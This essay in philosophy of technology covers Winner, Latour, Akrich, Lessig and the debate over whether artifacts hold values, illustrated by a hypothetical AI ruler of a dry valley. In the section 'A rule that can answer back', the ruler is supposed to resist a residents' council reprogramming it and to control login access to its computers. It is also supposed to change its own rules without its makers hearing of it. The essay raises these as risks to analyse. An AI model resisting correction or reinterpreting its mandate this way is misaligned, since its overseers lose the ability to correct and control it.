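Winner sorts such arguments by two questions. The first is whether a technology requires an arrangement of power, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, or is only strongly compatible with it. The second is whether the arrangement is internal, among the people who operate the technology, or external, in the society around them. Engels claimed that mills require an internal arrangement. Advocates of solar power claim that it is compatible with local democracy, an external arrangement, because communities can understand and control small,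 scattered systems more easily than huge power plants.

The atom bomb comes closest to actually requiring hierarchy. If a state wants no bomb to go off without an order, it is hard to see an alternative to a rigid chain of command. But this requirement applies only within the system that controls the bomb, and the person at the top may or may not be elected. Winner thought democracies have to find ways to keep the mentality of the chain of command from spreading to the rest of political life.

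Nuclear power is a less clear case. Winner quotes a writer who held that anyone who accepts it must also accept "a techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run it. Winner's own evidence comes from a 1975 legal study by Russell Ayres and concerns plutonium, which reactors produce and which power companies could recycle as fuel. Terrorists might steal it, so governments would come under pressure to vet workers, tap telephones and, after a theft, search the whole country for it. Winner takes this as a sign that better engineering could not fix the politics of nuclear power. Yet Ayres's study seems to show that the choice of fuel matters a great deal, because a government can decline to recycle plutonium and so remove much of the danger he had in mind.

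Winner was just as doubtful that solar power was inherently democratic. He thought its social effects would depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions that delivered the energy. For example, a village can own the panels on its roofs, or a single company can cover a desert with the same panels and sell the power to cities.

People who say that a technology requires hierarchy often have an interest in the hierarchy. Winner discusses the business historian Alfred Chandler, who argued that railways required the first administrative hierarchies in American business. As Winner reports it, Chandler's evidence is that small family firms could not run railways in most cases. This counts against family firms, but it does not show whether a railway could run if its staff elected the managers. Winner mentions car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible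 counterexamples and leaves the matter open. Feenberg takes a firmer position in *Critical Theory of Technology*, blaming the degradation of work on the undemocratic values that govern how technology develops rather than on technology itself.

Asking what would go wrong without a hierarchy helps show whether the technology requires it. A railway requires hierarchy if trains would otherwise collide, but not if the hierarchy merely makes staff easier for managers to direct. Winner observed that people dismiss moral objections to such arrangements by replying "that's no way to run a railroad," which is a good answer only if the hierarchy is needed to prevent collisions.

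### Does an AI ruler need keepers?

Suppose the dry valley's AI ruler governs everything, not just the reservoir. Whoever can alter it can govern through it, so the valley has to keep almost everyone away from the model and the computers it runs on. Somebody has to guard them, install repairs and decide whether a strange ruling is a fault, and few residents could tell a repair from a takeover. During an attack, the operators might have minutes to respond, like the crew of Engels's ship. The ruler is also in use every day, whereas a bomb can sit in a silo for decades. On this view, the technology requires a small group of experts who control computing and security, whatever the residents write in their constitution.

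The way companies build AI today seems to support this view. Only a handful train the most capable models, because few others can pay for the chips and engineers. But this evidence has the same weakness as Chandler's, since it shows only which organisations have succeeded under present conditions of funding and competition. A government or group of governments could pay for the training instead. Training a model also costs far more than running a copy of it, and some developers publish their trained models for download. Several bodies in the valley could each run a copy of the ruler and compare the rulings, making it harder for any one of them to tamper with its copy unnoticed.

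The security argument also has a gap. It shows that most people must be unable to alter the ruler, but not that the few who can alter it must be experts or be free to act alone. The valley could require an elected council and a jury drawn by lot to approve every change, and employ engineers to make the approved changes. Engels allowed that either a committee or a single delegate could settle questions on a railway. Emergencies are the exception, but the valley could give its operators emergency powers that lapse after a few days.

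On Winner's two questions, the political arrangements that go with an AI ruler fall out roughly as follows:

| | Among the people who run it | In the society around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Strict limits on who can alter the ruler, as with the bomb | Obedience to its decisions, though any ruler requires this |
| **Strongly compatible** | A small expert group in control, as with railway managers | A public unable to check the experts, the opposite of what solar advocates hope for |

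The controlling elite belongs in the lower row, but this is not very reassuring, because a strong tendency that nobody works against may have results that are hard to tell from those of a requirement. A council that does not understand the changes put before it will mostly approve what the engineers recommend. As the ruler governs more, everyone else also gets less practice at judging whether it governs well.

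If the safeguards let the council and the jury change the AI ruler whenever they agree to, they have the last word, and the AI is closer to a civil servant than to a ruler. The valley could instead seal the system so that nobody could alter it. It would then not have to trust anyone with the power to change the system, but the builders would have permanently decided whether water is allocated per head or per acre.

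## How a designer's decision keeps working after the designer has left

Sealing a machine is an extreme way to make a decision outlast the person who made it, and most designers don't need to do it. A carpenter who hangs a door determines which way it will open for decades after the job is done. The French sociologist Bruno Latour explained how this works using ordinary objects that most of his colleagues had ignored.

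In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) uses the term "delegation" for handing a task from a person to a thing. To find out which task a thing has taken over, he suggests imagining that it is missing and listing what people would have to do instead. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again afterwards, rather than just push a door.

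His main example is the door of a centre for the history of science in Paris, which visitors kept leaving open in winter. The centre could have hired a porter to close it, but it would have had to pay him and get him to do a dull job every day, and after two reliable months he could still fail on the sixty-second day. A strong spring is cheaper, but it slams the door on anyone who does not know to hurry through. A hydraulic closer avoids this by storing the energy of each visitor's push and releasing it slowly, but the visitor has to push hard. Latour says that neither his grandmother nor his small nephews could get through such a door without help. The door also hindered people carrying packages, who he thought were usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees.

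People who fit a closer like this want to keep the heat in, and may not think about frail users. The task of closing the door has moved from a porter to everyone who uses it, and some of them find it hard. Latour cites Winner when he says that such doors discriminate, but Joerges thinks Latour is partly mocking Winner, since on Latour's account the door would also discriminate against a millionaire carrying boxes. The door would hinder anyone carrying boxes, but a millionaire can usually avoid the problem by having someone else carry them.

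Delegation also changes when the work has to be done. An employer has to make sure a porter does the job every day, whereas a hinge takes nearly all its effort at installation and then needs only occasional oiling. This is the plainest sense in which a designer's decision keeps working without the designer. The device can still fail, though. Latour became interested in the Paris door because its closer had broken down and someone had put up a note saying it was on strike.

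Speed bumps show that delegation can also change people's reasons for complying. A town can slow its traffic with a police officer, a sign or a speed bump, which the French call a *gendarme couché* (a policeman lying down). Drivers slow down for the sign because they respect the law or fear a fine, but they slow down for the bump to protect their suspension, so the town no longer depends on their respect for the law. The town also loses the judgement of an officer, who could wave an ambulance through.

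*Technology is Society Made Durable* (Latour, 1991, in John Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters*) describes a hotel manager whose guests keep walking off with their room keys. He asks them to leave the keys at the desk, then puts up a sign, and finally fastens a heavy metal weight to each key. Now nearly everyone hands in the key, as he wanted, but they do it to get rid of the bulge in their pockets rather than to obey his request.

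Latour thought the weight worked only in combination with the manager's other efforts. He imagined a second manager who relies on the weights alone and stops reminding guests to return their keys. Only a few more guests return them, and the manager gives up in disgust. This thought experiment can't show how hotel guests really behave, but it is a useful warning against crediting an object with work that the people around it are still doing.

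### How to find a script

Madeleine Akrich, a colleague of Latour's, explains in her chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992) that designers have to guess at users' skills, motives and tastes, and that they build these guesses into the object. She calls the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out roles and the space in which people are to act them. Sometimes the guess is visible in the object's shape, as when a designer who assumes that labourers work in pairs makes a stake that only two people can drive in.

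Usually the designer's decision is harder to see, and a researcher has to compare the users the designers imagined with the actual users. Akrich did this with a solar lighting kit that a French government agency had promoted for poor countries. In Paris, engineers described it to her as a panel, a battery and a lamp. In Africa, she found that the wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so people could not adapt the kit to the size of their rooms. Shops outside the capital did not sell the right tubes or batteries. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and said he would come by twice a year. The only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach.

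Each of these choices had a sensible reason. Longer wires would have reduced performance, and the odd plugs and sealed batteries stopped people from tampering with the kit and breaking it. The designers left out a separate switch because somebody might have used it to get into the circuit. They were anxious for the kit to work under all conditions because their clients were the agency giving it away and the government receiving it, not the villagers. Together, the choices implied a user who would leave everything alone. Akrich admits that before she left Paris it had not occurred to her that the plugs might matter.

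Akrich's method is better evidence than a critic's reading of a design, because it can show that the reading is wrong. If villagers had been able to buy the tubes and reach the switch, she would not have found the script she describes. The method works less well on familiar devices, whose users have already learned to do what the design presumes. For these, she recommends reading manuals and contracts, studying disputes and breakdowns, or following the device to a country far from where it was made.

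Software that decides who is eligible for welfare benefits can have a script too. Suppose its online form does not accept an application without a home address. The programmers may have wanted the address only to send letters, but the form would stop homeless people from applying, and nobody testing it from an office would notice the problem.

### Software that regulates

Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does. He named four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the built features of the world. On a computer network, the architecture is code. One of his examples was the internet service America Online, whose chat rooms held at most 23 people. No rule forbade a 24th member from joining, but the software prevented it. The company had therefore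 limited the size of its members' public gatherings, though it may not have thought of the limit in those terms.

Unlike law, code can stop people before they act. A person who copies a book risks a legal penalty afterwards, but she can then argue to a judge that her copying was fair use, which American copyright law permits. Copy protection prevents her from making the copy, so there is no dispute in which a judge might agree with her.

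This also changes who has to take legal action. A tenant who thinks a charge is unlawful can refuse to pay and wait for her landlord to sue. If software takes the money from her account on the first of the month, she has to sue him and do without the money in the meantime. People who lack time or savings will often accept the loss. The homeless applicant is even worse off, because if the form never accepted the application, there may be no refusal to appeal.

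Engineers can choose how strictly a device enforces a rule. Latour's car flashed a light and sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt, which he could stand for about twenty seconds. An engineer could instead have kept the car from starting until the belt was fastened. A speed bump works more like a fine than a wall, because drivers can go over it as fast as they like if they are willing to pay for the damage. Similarly, a benefits office could have its program pay doubtful claims and flag them for later checking, or block them until the claimant proves her case. In practice, the people who write the software's specification may make this choice, which determines who bears the risk of a mistake.

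### What designers fail to control

The philosopher Don Ihde thinks that stories like these give designers too much credit. He uses the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that designers can build a technology's purpose and use into it. The name echoes the intentional fallacy in literary criticism, the supposed mistake of thinking that an author's intention settles what a poem means. His examples include the typewriter and the telephone, which their early developers intended as aids for people who could not see or hear well, but which were soon put to other uses.

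Users also resist designers' decisions, and Latour concluded that no artifact is proof against this. He told of having a mechanic disconnect the link between his seat belt and his car's ignition. Engineers could respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes, but he could then drive with the door open. Latour also described a Berlin lock whose key had two identical ends. A tenant who had opened the door could get her key back only by pushing it through to the other side and locking the door behind her. But a careless or malicious tenant could turn the key while the door was open, and the bolt would then keep the door from closing.

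Latour (2004), in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, doubted that anyone could reliably read a designer's intention from a design. His own building in Paris dates from the era of Baron Haussmann's rebuilding. It has a wide staircase with a lift for the owners of the flats and a steep, narrow one that climbs six storeys to the old servants' rooms. The architects wanted to keep servants away from their employers. The servants are gone, and the narrow stairs are now used by students, whom the architects never had in mind. Robert Moses's parkways also departed from their intended purpose. He had planned them as a link between the city and nature, but by the 1960s, Joerges notes, they were among the most congested highways in the world.

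The staircase supports Ihde's view about purposes but also shows its limits. The reason for the narrow stairs disappeared with the servants, but the stairs still make life harder for whoever has the cheapest rooms. A constraint can therefore outlast the designer's aim in building it. Ihde is right that designers can't determine what people will do with a thing, but they can often impose constraints that people will have to put up with. In the dry valley, a rule that gives water by the acre might have begun as a way of feeding people. If the landowners later covered their fields with solar panels, a simple program following the rule would still send them the water.

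Joerges makes a different objection, that the power of a built thing comes from its authorisation rather than its shape. Authorisation here means the accepted rules about who owns the thing, who may use it and who can enforce those rules. A wall around a garden keeps strangers out largely because the garden is somebody's property. If the owner lost her title to the land, the new owner could knock a gate through the wall. Joerges adds that one can trace such constraints to a building's form only rarely, and in trivial senses.

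This is too strong, because the shape of a thing explains what it does to people. A low bridge will take the roof off a tall bus whatever the driver believes about property rights, and a person in a wheelchair may have every right to enter a town hall but be unable to climb its steps. Joerges concedes that anyone who tries to go through a wall will end up with a bleeding head. But he is right that authorisation explains much of why these effects last. The steps still block the door because the people who could replace them have not done so.

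### What makes a decision last

These arguments suggest that how long an embedded decision lasts depends on four conditions. One is how hard the artifact is to change. Latour says that undoing the political bigotry of his building would mean taking it apart stone by stone, and this is why the students still climb. Moses, if his engineer Sidney Shapiro remembered correctly, valued bridges for the same reason. An artifact can also become harder to change after it is finished, as people arrange their lives around it. Ein Habar describes how American cities came to depend on cars after highways cut through their centres, displacing about a million people. Some cities are now removing these roads, which takes much less time than changing where people live and work. When New Haven took out part of an expressway without planning for the residents' needs, the main result was that more commuters drove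 into the city.

A decision also lasts longer if the people it affects have no alternative. A guest who hates heavy keys can choose another hotel. Akrich's study of electrification in the Ivory Coast describes people with much less choice. Village elders had allocated the collectively owned land, and the authorities would bring electricity only once that land was permanently divided into public and private property. The villagers could refuse, but they would then lose the hope of better teachers and health care that came with electricity.

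The difficulty of working around an artifact also matters, and it varies from person to person. Latour, for example, had a mechanic, and many drivers don't. A rule that skilled people can easily escape may last longer because those best able to campaign against it have no reason to.

The last condition is continued authorisation, which means that whoever has the right to remove the artifact must keep leaving it in place. Akrich cited the Ivory Coast case against Winner's idea that some technologies are inherently political. In her view, even when an electricity network had obvious political effects, the people who would live with it first had to agree to it. After that, its poles and cables ran along the new public land, which made the agreement hard to reverse. In some recently built towns, the government collected local taxes through the electricity bill.

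Here is a rough score for four artifacts. "Strong" means that the condition does a lot to keep the original decision in force.

| | Cost of changing it | Lack of alternatives | Difficulty of working round it | Continued authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low bridge** | Strong: someone has to rebuild it | Weak: other roads and trains | Strong for a tall bus, weak for a passenger with a car | Strong: it stands unless somebody acts |
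| **Speed bump** | Weak: a small road crew can remove it | Weak: there is often another street | Weak: a sturdy car can take it fast | Medium: the council can reverse its vote |
| **Benefits-eligibility program** | Medium: new code is cheap, but finding and testing the faulty rule may not be | Strong: no other office pays the benefit | Medium: depends on whether staff can override it | Medium: a legislature or court can stop it, if it learns of the rule |
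| **AI ruler** | Weak at first, stronger as people plan around its decisions | Strong: residents would have to leave | Potentially very strong | Uncertain: depends on who controls the right to alter it |

The bridge, the most famous case, scores well mainly because it is heavy. The benefits program has no physical bulk but may still have more power over the people it affects, since they can't take their claims elsewhere. A bridge stays up if everyone forgets about it, but a program stops unless somebody pays for the computers and renews the contracts. Its owners therefore have regular occasions to reconsider it, though they may renew it for years without looking at its rules.

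### A rule that can answer back

The most important difference between an AI ruler and the other three artifacts is that the ruler would interpret its instructions. Unlike the narrow staircase, which can't register that the servants have gone, an AI ruler could notice that the valley's fields no longer grow food and conclude that its makers had meant the water for crops. The makers' purpose would then outlive their rule, the reverse of what happened with the staircase. They would also influence disputes they had never imagined. But somebody has to decide how freely the ruler may reinterpret its instructions, and a ruler that reads them very freely may end up with a policy that none of its makers would recognise.

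An AI ruler could also adapt. In Latour's stories, engineers have to revise a design each time a user finds a way around it, so the design works only as long as somebody keeps repairing it. An AI ruler could make the repairs itself. If farmers began to register their lawns as fields to get more water, it could detect the pattern and change its definition of a field that afternoon, without its makers returning or even hearing about it. This could make it very difficult to work around, although clever residents might also find ways to fool it that would never fool a human official.

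Finally, the ruler might defend its own settings. A bridge is hard to alter only because it is heavy, but a ruler with orders to enforce the acreage rule might treat a plan to reprogram it as another attempt to evade the rule. It would only have to apply to the residents' council the reasoning it already applies to a farmer with an illegal pipe, so it would not need to fear being switched off or to love power. This assumes that the ruler holds to its makers' aims, which trained models do not always do, and that it has some means of resisting, such as control over who may log in to its computers.

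The last possibility affects authorisation, the condition that Joerges thought decisive. Some public body always has the right to change a bridge. An AI ruler that also settles legal disputes, however, may have to rule on who is entitled to alter it. Supreme courts already decide questions about their own powers, but judges retire and other people choose their successors. The makers of an AI ruler could copy this by having its authority lapse every ten years unless the residents vote to renew it, though someone other than the ruler would have to count the votes.

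## Whether an artifact can itself hold values

A speed bump keeps slowing drivers after the people who installed it have left. One can say that the bump itself embodies the value of safety, or that the town council valued safety and had the bump built for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether these descriptions really differ. Most philosophers of technology now think that artifacts can embody values, and Heyndels noted in 2023 that explicit defences of the view that artifacts are value-neutral are hard to find, with Joseph Pitt's as the clear exception.

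Four examples show how the rival views differ. Two of them, a kitchen knife and a sea dike, come from the philosophers. The third is a low bridge like those on Long Island, except that its builder is known to have wanted only to save money. The fourth is an AI model that a city has trained on old records to rank residents' repair requests by urgency. It ranks requests in fluent, formal English above equally urgent ones in broken English, which nobody at the city foresaw.

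### Pitt's challenge

In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, 2014), Pitt holds that artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. Someone who values honesty, for example, tries to be honest. A bridge endorses nothing and has no motives, so it has no values under this definition.

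If, by definition, only people can have values, then neutrality is true by definition too. Pitt thought it would be cheating to win that way, so he added two arguments.

One objection, from Pitt, is that anyone who says an artifact holds values should be able to show them. The drawings of Moses's overpass give its height, but that is only a number, and so is the depth of the roadbed on the same drawing. Pitt asks how a critic can tell, without being arbitrary, that the height is one of Moses's values and the depth is not. When he looks at the finished bridge, he sees bricks and stones, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

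Pitt's other argument is that too many values go into any artifact for anyone to pick out one as the artifact's own. When a company designs a device to a client's specification, managers, engineers, production staff and marketers all make decisions, and each decision reflects somebody's values. Pitt concludes that even if artifacts did embody values, saying so would tell us nothing significant, and he mainly defends this weaker claim.

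The demand to point to the value would also rule out a bridge's strength, which no one can point to on a drawing. An engineer calculates strength from the numbers and the load. To work out whom the bridge keeps off the road, she would also need to know how tall the buses are and who rides in them. Still, the height of the arch affects the answer and the depth of the roadbed does not, which is the difference Pitt asked for.

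The argument from many values works better against the vague claim that a thing embodies a whole society's values. It is weak against specific claims, because many people's decisions can add up to one definite effect. Hundreds of clerks with different priorities may have decided which of a city's old repair requests were urgent, but the model trained on their decisions still has a tendency that anyone can measure by submitting the same request in two styles of English.

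### Miller's reply

Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An artifact embodies values in more than a trivial sense only if people can identify them empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values in this way.
3. Therefore artifacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Miller rejects both premises, and also denies that values in technology are trivial. He objects to the requirement that people can identify the values, because a value may be present without anyone recognising it. Dividers on a city bench, for example, keep homeless people from lying down, and many people who sit there never notice. He also replaces Pitt's definition, counting as a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A person can value excellence in archery,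 for instance, without any urge to practise or watch it. This definition does not settle in advance whether things can hold values.

Miller disputes the claim that people cannot identify values in artifacts, pointing out that designers sometimes write them down. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. For artifacts without such documents, he proposes a test. An artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The last condition is hard to meet. Miller thinks that bench dividers embody hostility to the homeless, but a city could reply that they help older people stand up.

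Pitt argues that embedded values are trivial because all human decisions involve values, including decisions about technology. Miller answers that values in artifacts are special because they last. Old software stays in use partly because the people who wrote it have usually left, and their successors are afraid to replace code they do not fully understand. In 2016, for example, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

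This shows that decisions about technology can matter for a long time, which answers the charge of triviality, but not that the artifact itself holds values. Pitt could accept everything said about the floppy disks and still argue that only the effect of somebody's values has lasted.

### Designing for a value

In *Can technology embody values?*, from the same collection, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes (2014) first concede much to defenders of neutrality. They doubt that a knife's usefulness for cutting is a value, since it gives nobody a reason to cut anything. They look instead for final value, which a thing has for its own sake and not merely as a means. A thing can have final value because of its relation to something else, as a ring may be precious because it belonged to one's mother. For artifacts, they think the important relation is to the designers' intentions.

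Van de Poel and Kroes hold that an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can help to achieve that value in the right circumstances, and can do so because its makers designed it for that value. Good intentions alone are not enough. People may cherish pacemakers because engineers designed them to save lives, but they would have no reason to cherish a model so badly designed that it was likely to kill. A useful effect is not enough either. A museum can protect its paintings with a hygrometer, which measures humidity, but hygrometers in general are not for protecting paintings, so van de Poel and Kroes deny that they embody that value.

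A sea dike meets both conditions. Engineers design dikes to legal safety standards, and it is hard to describe what a dike is for without mentioning safety from floods. Cutting bread with an ordinary kitchen knife may help to keep someone healthy, but the knife does not meet both conditions for health, because it is for cutting and its makers did not design it for health.

Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artifact embodies and the value people realise by using it. If someone installs a speed bump on a racetrack to test the drivers' skill, the bump still embodies traffic safety, even though it makes nobody there safer. Designers can therefore fail either by building something that cannot serve their purpose, or by building something that can but that people use for something else.

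For the sake of argument, van de Poel and Kroes accept Winner's story about Moses and conclude that his bridges embodied racism. In that story, Moses intended the overpasses to keep people from the beach, though this was a side effect rather than their function. A bridge built to the same height only to save money would stop the same buses but would not meet their conditions for embodying racism. Likewise, the city's model would not meet their conditions for embodying a bias towards formal English.

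Strictly speaking, they have not ruled these cases out, because they say in a note that their conditions are sufficient and leave open whether they are also necessary. But they deny that the knife embodies health partly because nobody designed it for health, and that reason holds only if such an intention is necessary. Their critics have read them as saying that it is.

### Leaving the designer out

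Michael Klenk, the most thorough of these critics, objects that intentions are often impossible to discover. Two factories could make identical devices from the same plans but with different aims, and the devices would then embody different values, though nobody could tell by inspecting them. He also objects that, on the intention account, the designer's intention permanently fixes an artifact's value at the start, which he compares to original sin. The artifact can lose that value when it no longer works as designed, but it cannot acquire a new one from its users, such as the people who adapted portable cassette players to play religious sermons.

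Klenk relies instead on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what things offer to the creatures around them. A chair affords sitting, and it affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. An affordance therefore depends on both the thing and the person, but not on anyone using it, since an empty chair still affords sitting.

According to Klenk, an artifact embodies a value if and only if, in given conditions, it gives some set of people an ability that there is reason to respond to positively or negatively. The value is positive or negative depending on which response there is reason for. On this account, an assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) agrees with Klenk that accounts based on designed properties have shortcomings, and also turns to affordances.

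With enough patience, however, a person can use almost anything to do almost anything. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer kills someone with a spoon over many years. To avoid counting spoons as evil because of such uses, he grades affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are. A kitchen knife is then mixed, because it makes both cooking and stabbing easy for nearly everybody.

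Grading an artifact by how many people it serves under normal circumstances is risky when the question is political. The steps of a town hall let nearly everyone in under normal circumstances, so they score very well even though they exclude people in wheelchairs, who hardly affect the score. Klenk's definition can account for this exclusion, because one can ask what the steps allow wheelchair users in particular to do. But someone has to think of asking about that group, and the architect did not.

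His definition also concerns abilities that artifacts give people, whereas a low bridge matters because of what it prevents people from doing. Longo and Coeckelbergh discuss the sociologist Jenny Davis's vocabulary for this as an extension of Winner's work. In her terms, artifacts can request, demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and a low bridge may allow cars and refuse buses. The verbs are metaphors, but they help distinguish making an action harder from making it impossible.

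### Where the accounts disagree

Van de Poel and Kroes themselves discussed the knife and the dike. Most of the other entries below apply a philosopher's definition to a case he did not discuss.

| | Pitt | Van de Poel and Kroes | Miller | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen knife** | No value | No value: it is for cutting | None shown: cutting is not a value-laden function | Mixed: easy cooking, easy stabbing |
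| **Sea dike** | No value | Safety | Safety | Safety, while it keeps the water out |
| **Low bridge, only to save money** | No value | No racism, if intention is necessary | None shown: the saving justifies the height | Negative, where buses would otherwise run |
| **AI model with unforeseen behaviour** | No value | No bias, if intention is necessary | Unclear | Negative: it gives some residents an unfair advantage |

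Everyone but Pitt agrees about the dike, because it does what its makers intended. The cheap bridge excludes people, though nobody intended it to, so philosophers who judge by intention deny that it embodies exclusion, while those who judge by effect say it does.

Klenk's answer about the bridge can also change over time. While buses are banned from the road, as on Long Island, the bridge makes no difference to bus passengers, but it starts to exclude them if the city repeals the ban.

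Miller's test clears the bridge, because saving money is a reasonable justification for building low. But he also describes colour film that captured light skin better than dark, whose standard calibration card showed a white woman, and a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. He says that such seemingly unintended results may reveal the makers' tacit racist judgments about what their users needed. By the same reasoning, a builder who saved money on the arch may have tacitly judged that bus passengers were not worth the expense. This is plausible if the builder had reason to expect buses, but otherwise it is hard to see what judgment the height could reveal.

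The AI model is an even harder case, because nobody at the city chose the numbers inside it, whereas the builder of the cheap bridge chose its height. The engineers chose the records and the training method, and the training produced the numbers. They could give good reasons for using the records, but they made no decision about formal English that they could be asked to justify, so Miller's test is hard to apply. Klenk's definition applies more easily, since one can compare how quickly different residents get their repairs. It still has to be stretched somewhat, because most of those residents don't use the model themselves, as they would a chair, but have it used on them by a clerk.

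### The rules and people around a model

Van de Poel (2020) later adapted the designer-based view to such cases. *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* says that an AI system, like an airport, consists of artifacts, people and institutions, meaning the rules that people follow. An AI system also contains artificial agents and technical norms, which are rules that govern how those agents interact with everything else. The values that the system embodies are still those that result from design activities meant to embed them.

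This is an improvement, because residents deal with the whole system and not just the model. Suppose the city requires a clerk to read every request near the bottom of the list each week and move up any that the model has misjudged. The system as a whole might then embody fairness, even if the model does not. A rule can also make the system unfair, even with a much better model. If the city closed low-ranked requests unread after thirty days, some people would never get their repairs.

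An AI system may also change after its designers finish it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that machine learning can lead systems to adapt in ways that "disembody" the values in them. For example, if the city kept retraining its model on recent rankings, small errors might accumulate until the system was no longer fair. One proposed remedy is to build moral reasoning into the AI. Van de Poel, in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this may well reduce human control and add to unintended consequences. He proposes that people set "meta-values" for how such systems may evolve, and that they experiment responsibly with the systems.

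The word "disembody" describes only the loss of a value. Suppose that retraining has removed the fairness the city designed for and left a steady advantage for people who write formal English. If embodied values can come only from design activities meant to embed them, the system has lost one value and gained none. Residents who wait longer for repairs because they don't write formal English would find that description odd. Klenk found much the same problem in the original account, in which an artifact's value could disappear but not change into a different one.

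Klenk's approach has a drawback here too. If a system changes often, what it affords may change as well, and a finding from March may be out of date by June. Longo and Coeckelbergh worried about this constant recalibration, though the city can deal with it by retesting the repair model after each round of training.

### The artifact's politics and the designer's power

Responsibility is one reason the dispute matters to people outside philosophy. Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality so that they can blame machines for what they did themselves. When a car's brakes fail and the car hits a child, he says, the fault lies with the driver who neglected the brakes or with the people who made, fitted or inspected them. Miller replies that neutrality is just as convenient an excuse. At Nuremberg, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer presented himself as an architect who had dealt only with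 technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", which he attributed to the apparent moral neutrality of technology. More recently, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assessed an exchange between Pitt and David Morrow that also links the values in technology to moral responsibility.

Speer's case shows that people can abuse the neutrality thesis, and Pitt may be right that they can abuse its denial. Neither kind of abuse shows which view is true. We also could not tell who is responsible for an artifact's effects just by knowing whether it holds values, because the claim that an artifact has politics is separate from the claim that its designer has power. The first, in Winner's sense of politics, is about how the artifact affects arrangements of power among people, while the second is about what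 its designer was able to decide for them.

The cheap bridge has politics if it keeps bus passengers off a road that others can use, even though its builder never made a decision about them. The reverse is also possible. Pitt imagines that Moses's low overpasses lead manufacturers to sell lower buses. Moses would still have had the power to set the bridges' height, but they would no longer keep out the passengers he wanted to exclude.

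The argument about an AI ruler does not depend on artifacts holding values. Pitt could accept its first premise, that a design can settle a dispute. He allows that Moses may have put certain structures in place because of his prejudices, if he had any, and denies only that the structures are themselves prejudiced. The third premise, that the makers' choices settle such disputes, needs evidence about the makers. How much of that evidence a critic already has depends on which definition she used.

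Under van de Poel and Kroes's definition, a critic who wants to show that the dry valley's water ruler is biased towards the farms has to show that somebody designed it for that purpose, so proving the bias also proves that someone chose it. Under Klenk's definition, she need only show what the ruler does for farmers and townspeople and that there is reason to object. This would not establish whether anyone chose the bias, so to show that the ruler's makers had power over the town, she would need further evidence, such as a test result that they saw and ignored.

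## What neutrality and impartiality leave for the designer to decide

If a resident of the dry valley accused the water ruler of bias, its makers would probably answer that it was neutral. They could mean at least four things. They might mean that nobody set out to help the farms or the town. They might mean that the ruler follows the same procedure for everyone, which is what the swap test checks. They might make the bolder claim that its decisions affect both sides equally. Or they might mean that they can defend its rule with reasons that farmers and townspeople could all accept without giving up their own views of what the valley is for.

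A ruler can be neutral in some of these senses but not in others. Suppose the makers build in the acreage rule because they believe that watering crops is the best way to feed everyone. They have no partisan aim, and the ruler measures every field the same way. But a family in a flat gets almost no water, so the effects are very unequal, and the townspeople are unlikely to accept the makers' reasons.

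Claims about aims and effects are also hard to check. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, and that a decision's consequences are uncertain in advance. Whether effects are equal also depends on the unit of measurement. Giving every household the same number of litres makes the farms fail, while cutting everyone's supply by the same percentage in a drought still leaves the most water with the people who already had the most.

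Acceptable reasons do narrow the options. Both sides could probably agree that nobody should go without drinking water, which settles the first few litres a day for each person, but they would still disagree about most of the water in the reservoir.

Fisher and colleagues argue that compromise and inaction don't avoid the problem either, because a moderate view is still a political position and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. In the valley, a rule based half on headcount and half on acreage would be a third policy with its own winners, and a ruler that left the valves alone would favour whoever had the widest pipe. Every option is therefore a position, but some may be more partial than others. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they think AI developers should try to approximate it.

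### Biased relative to what?

Batya Friedman, who studies how people and computers interact, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a standard account of bias in computer systems in 1996. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A program that loses one application in a thousand at random is faulty but not biased, because its errors aren't systematic. A lender that systematically turns down people who never repay isn't biased either, because it isn't treating them unfairly.

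They identified three sources of bias, which *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises as society, the construction of the system and its operation. Preexisting bias comes from society, and may be why the city's repair model favours formal English. Technical bias comes from the construction of the system, as when a program sorts equally urgent requests by surname and the clerks never reach the second half of the alphabet. Emergent bias appears in use, often because the users have changed. A program written for a town where everyone reads English may exclude newcomers who don't.

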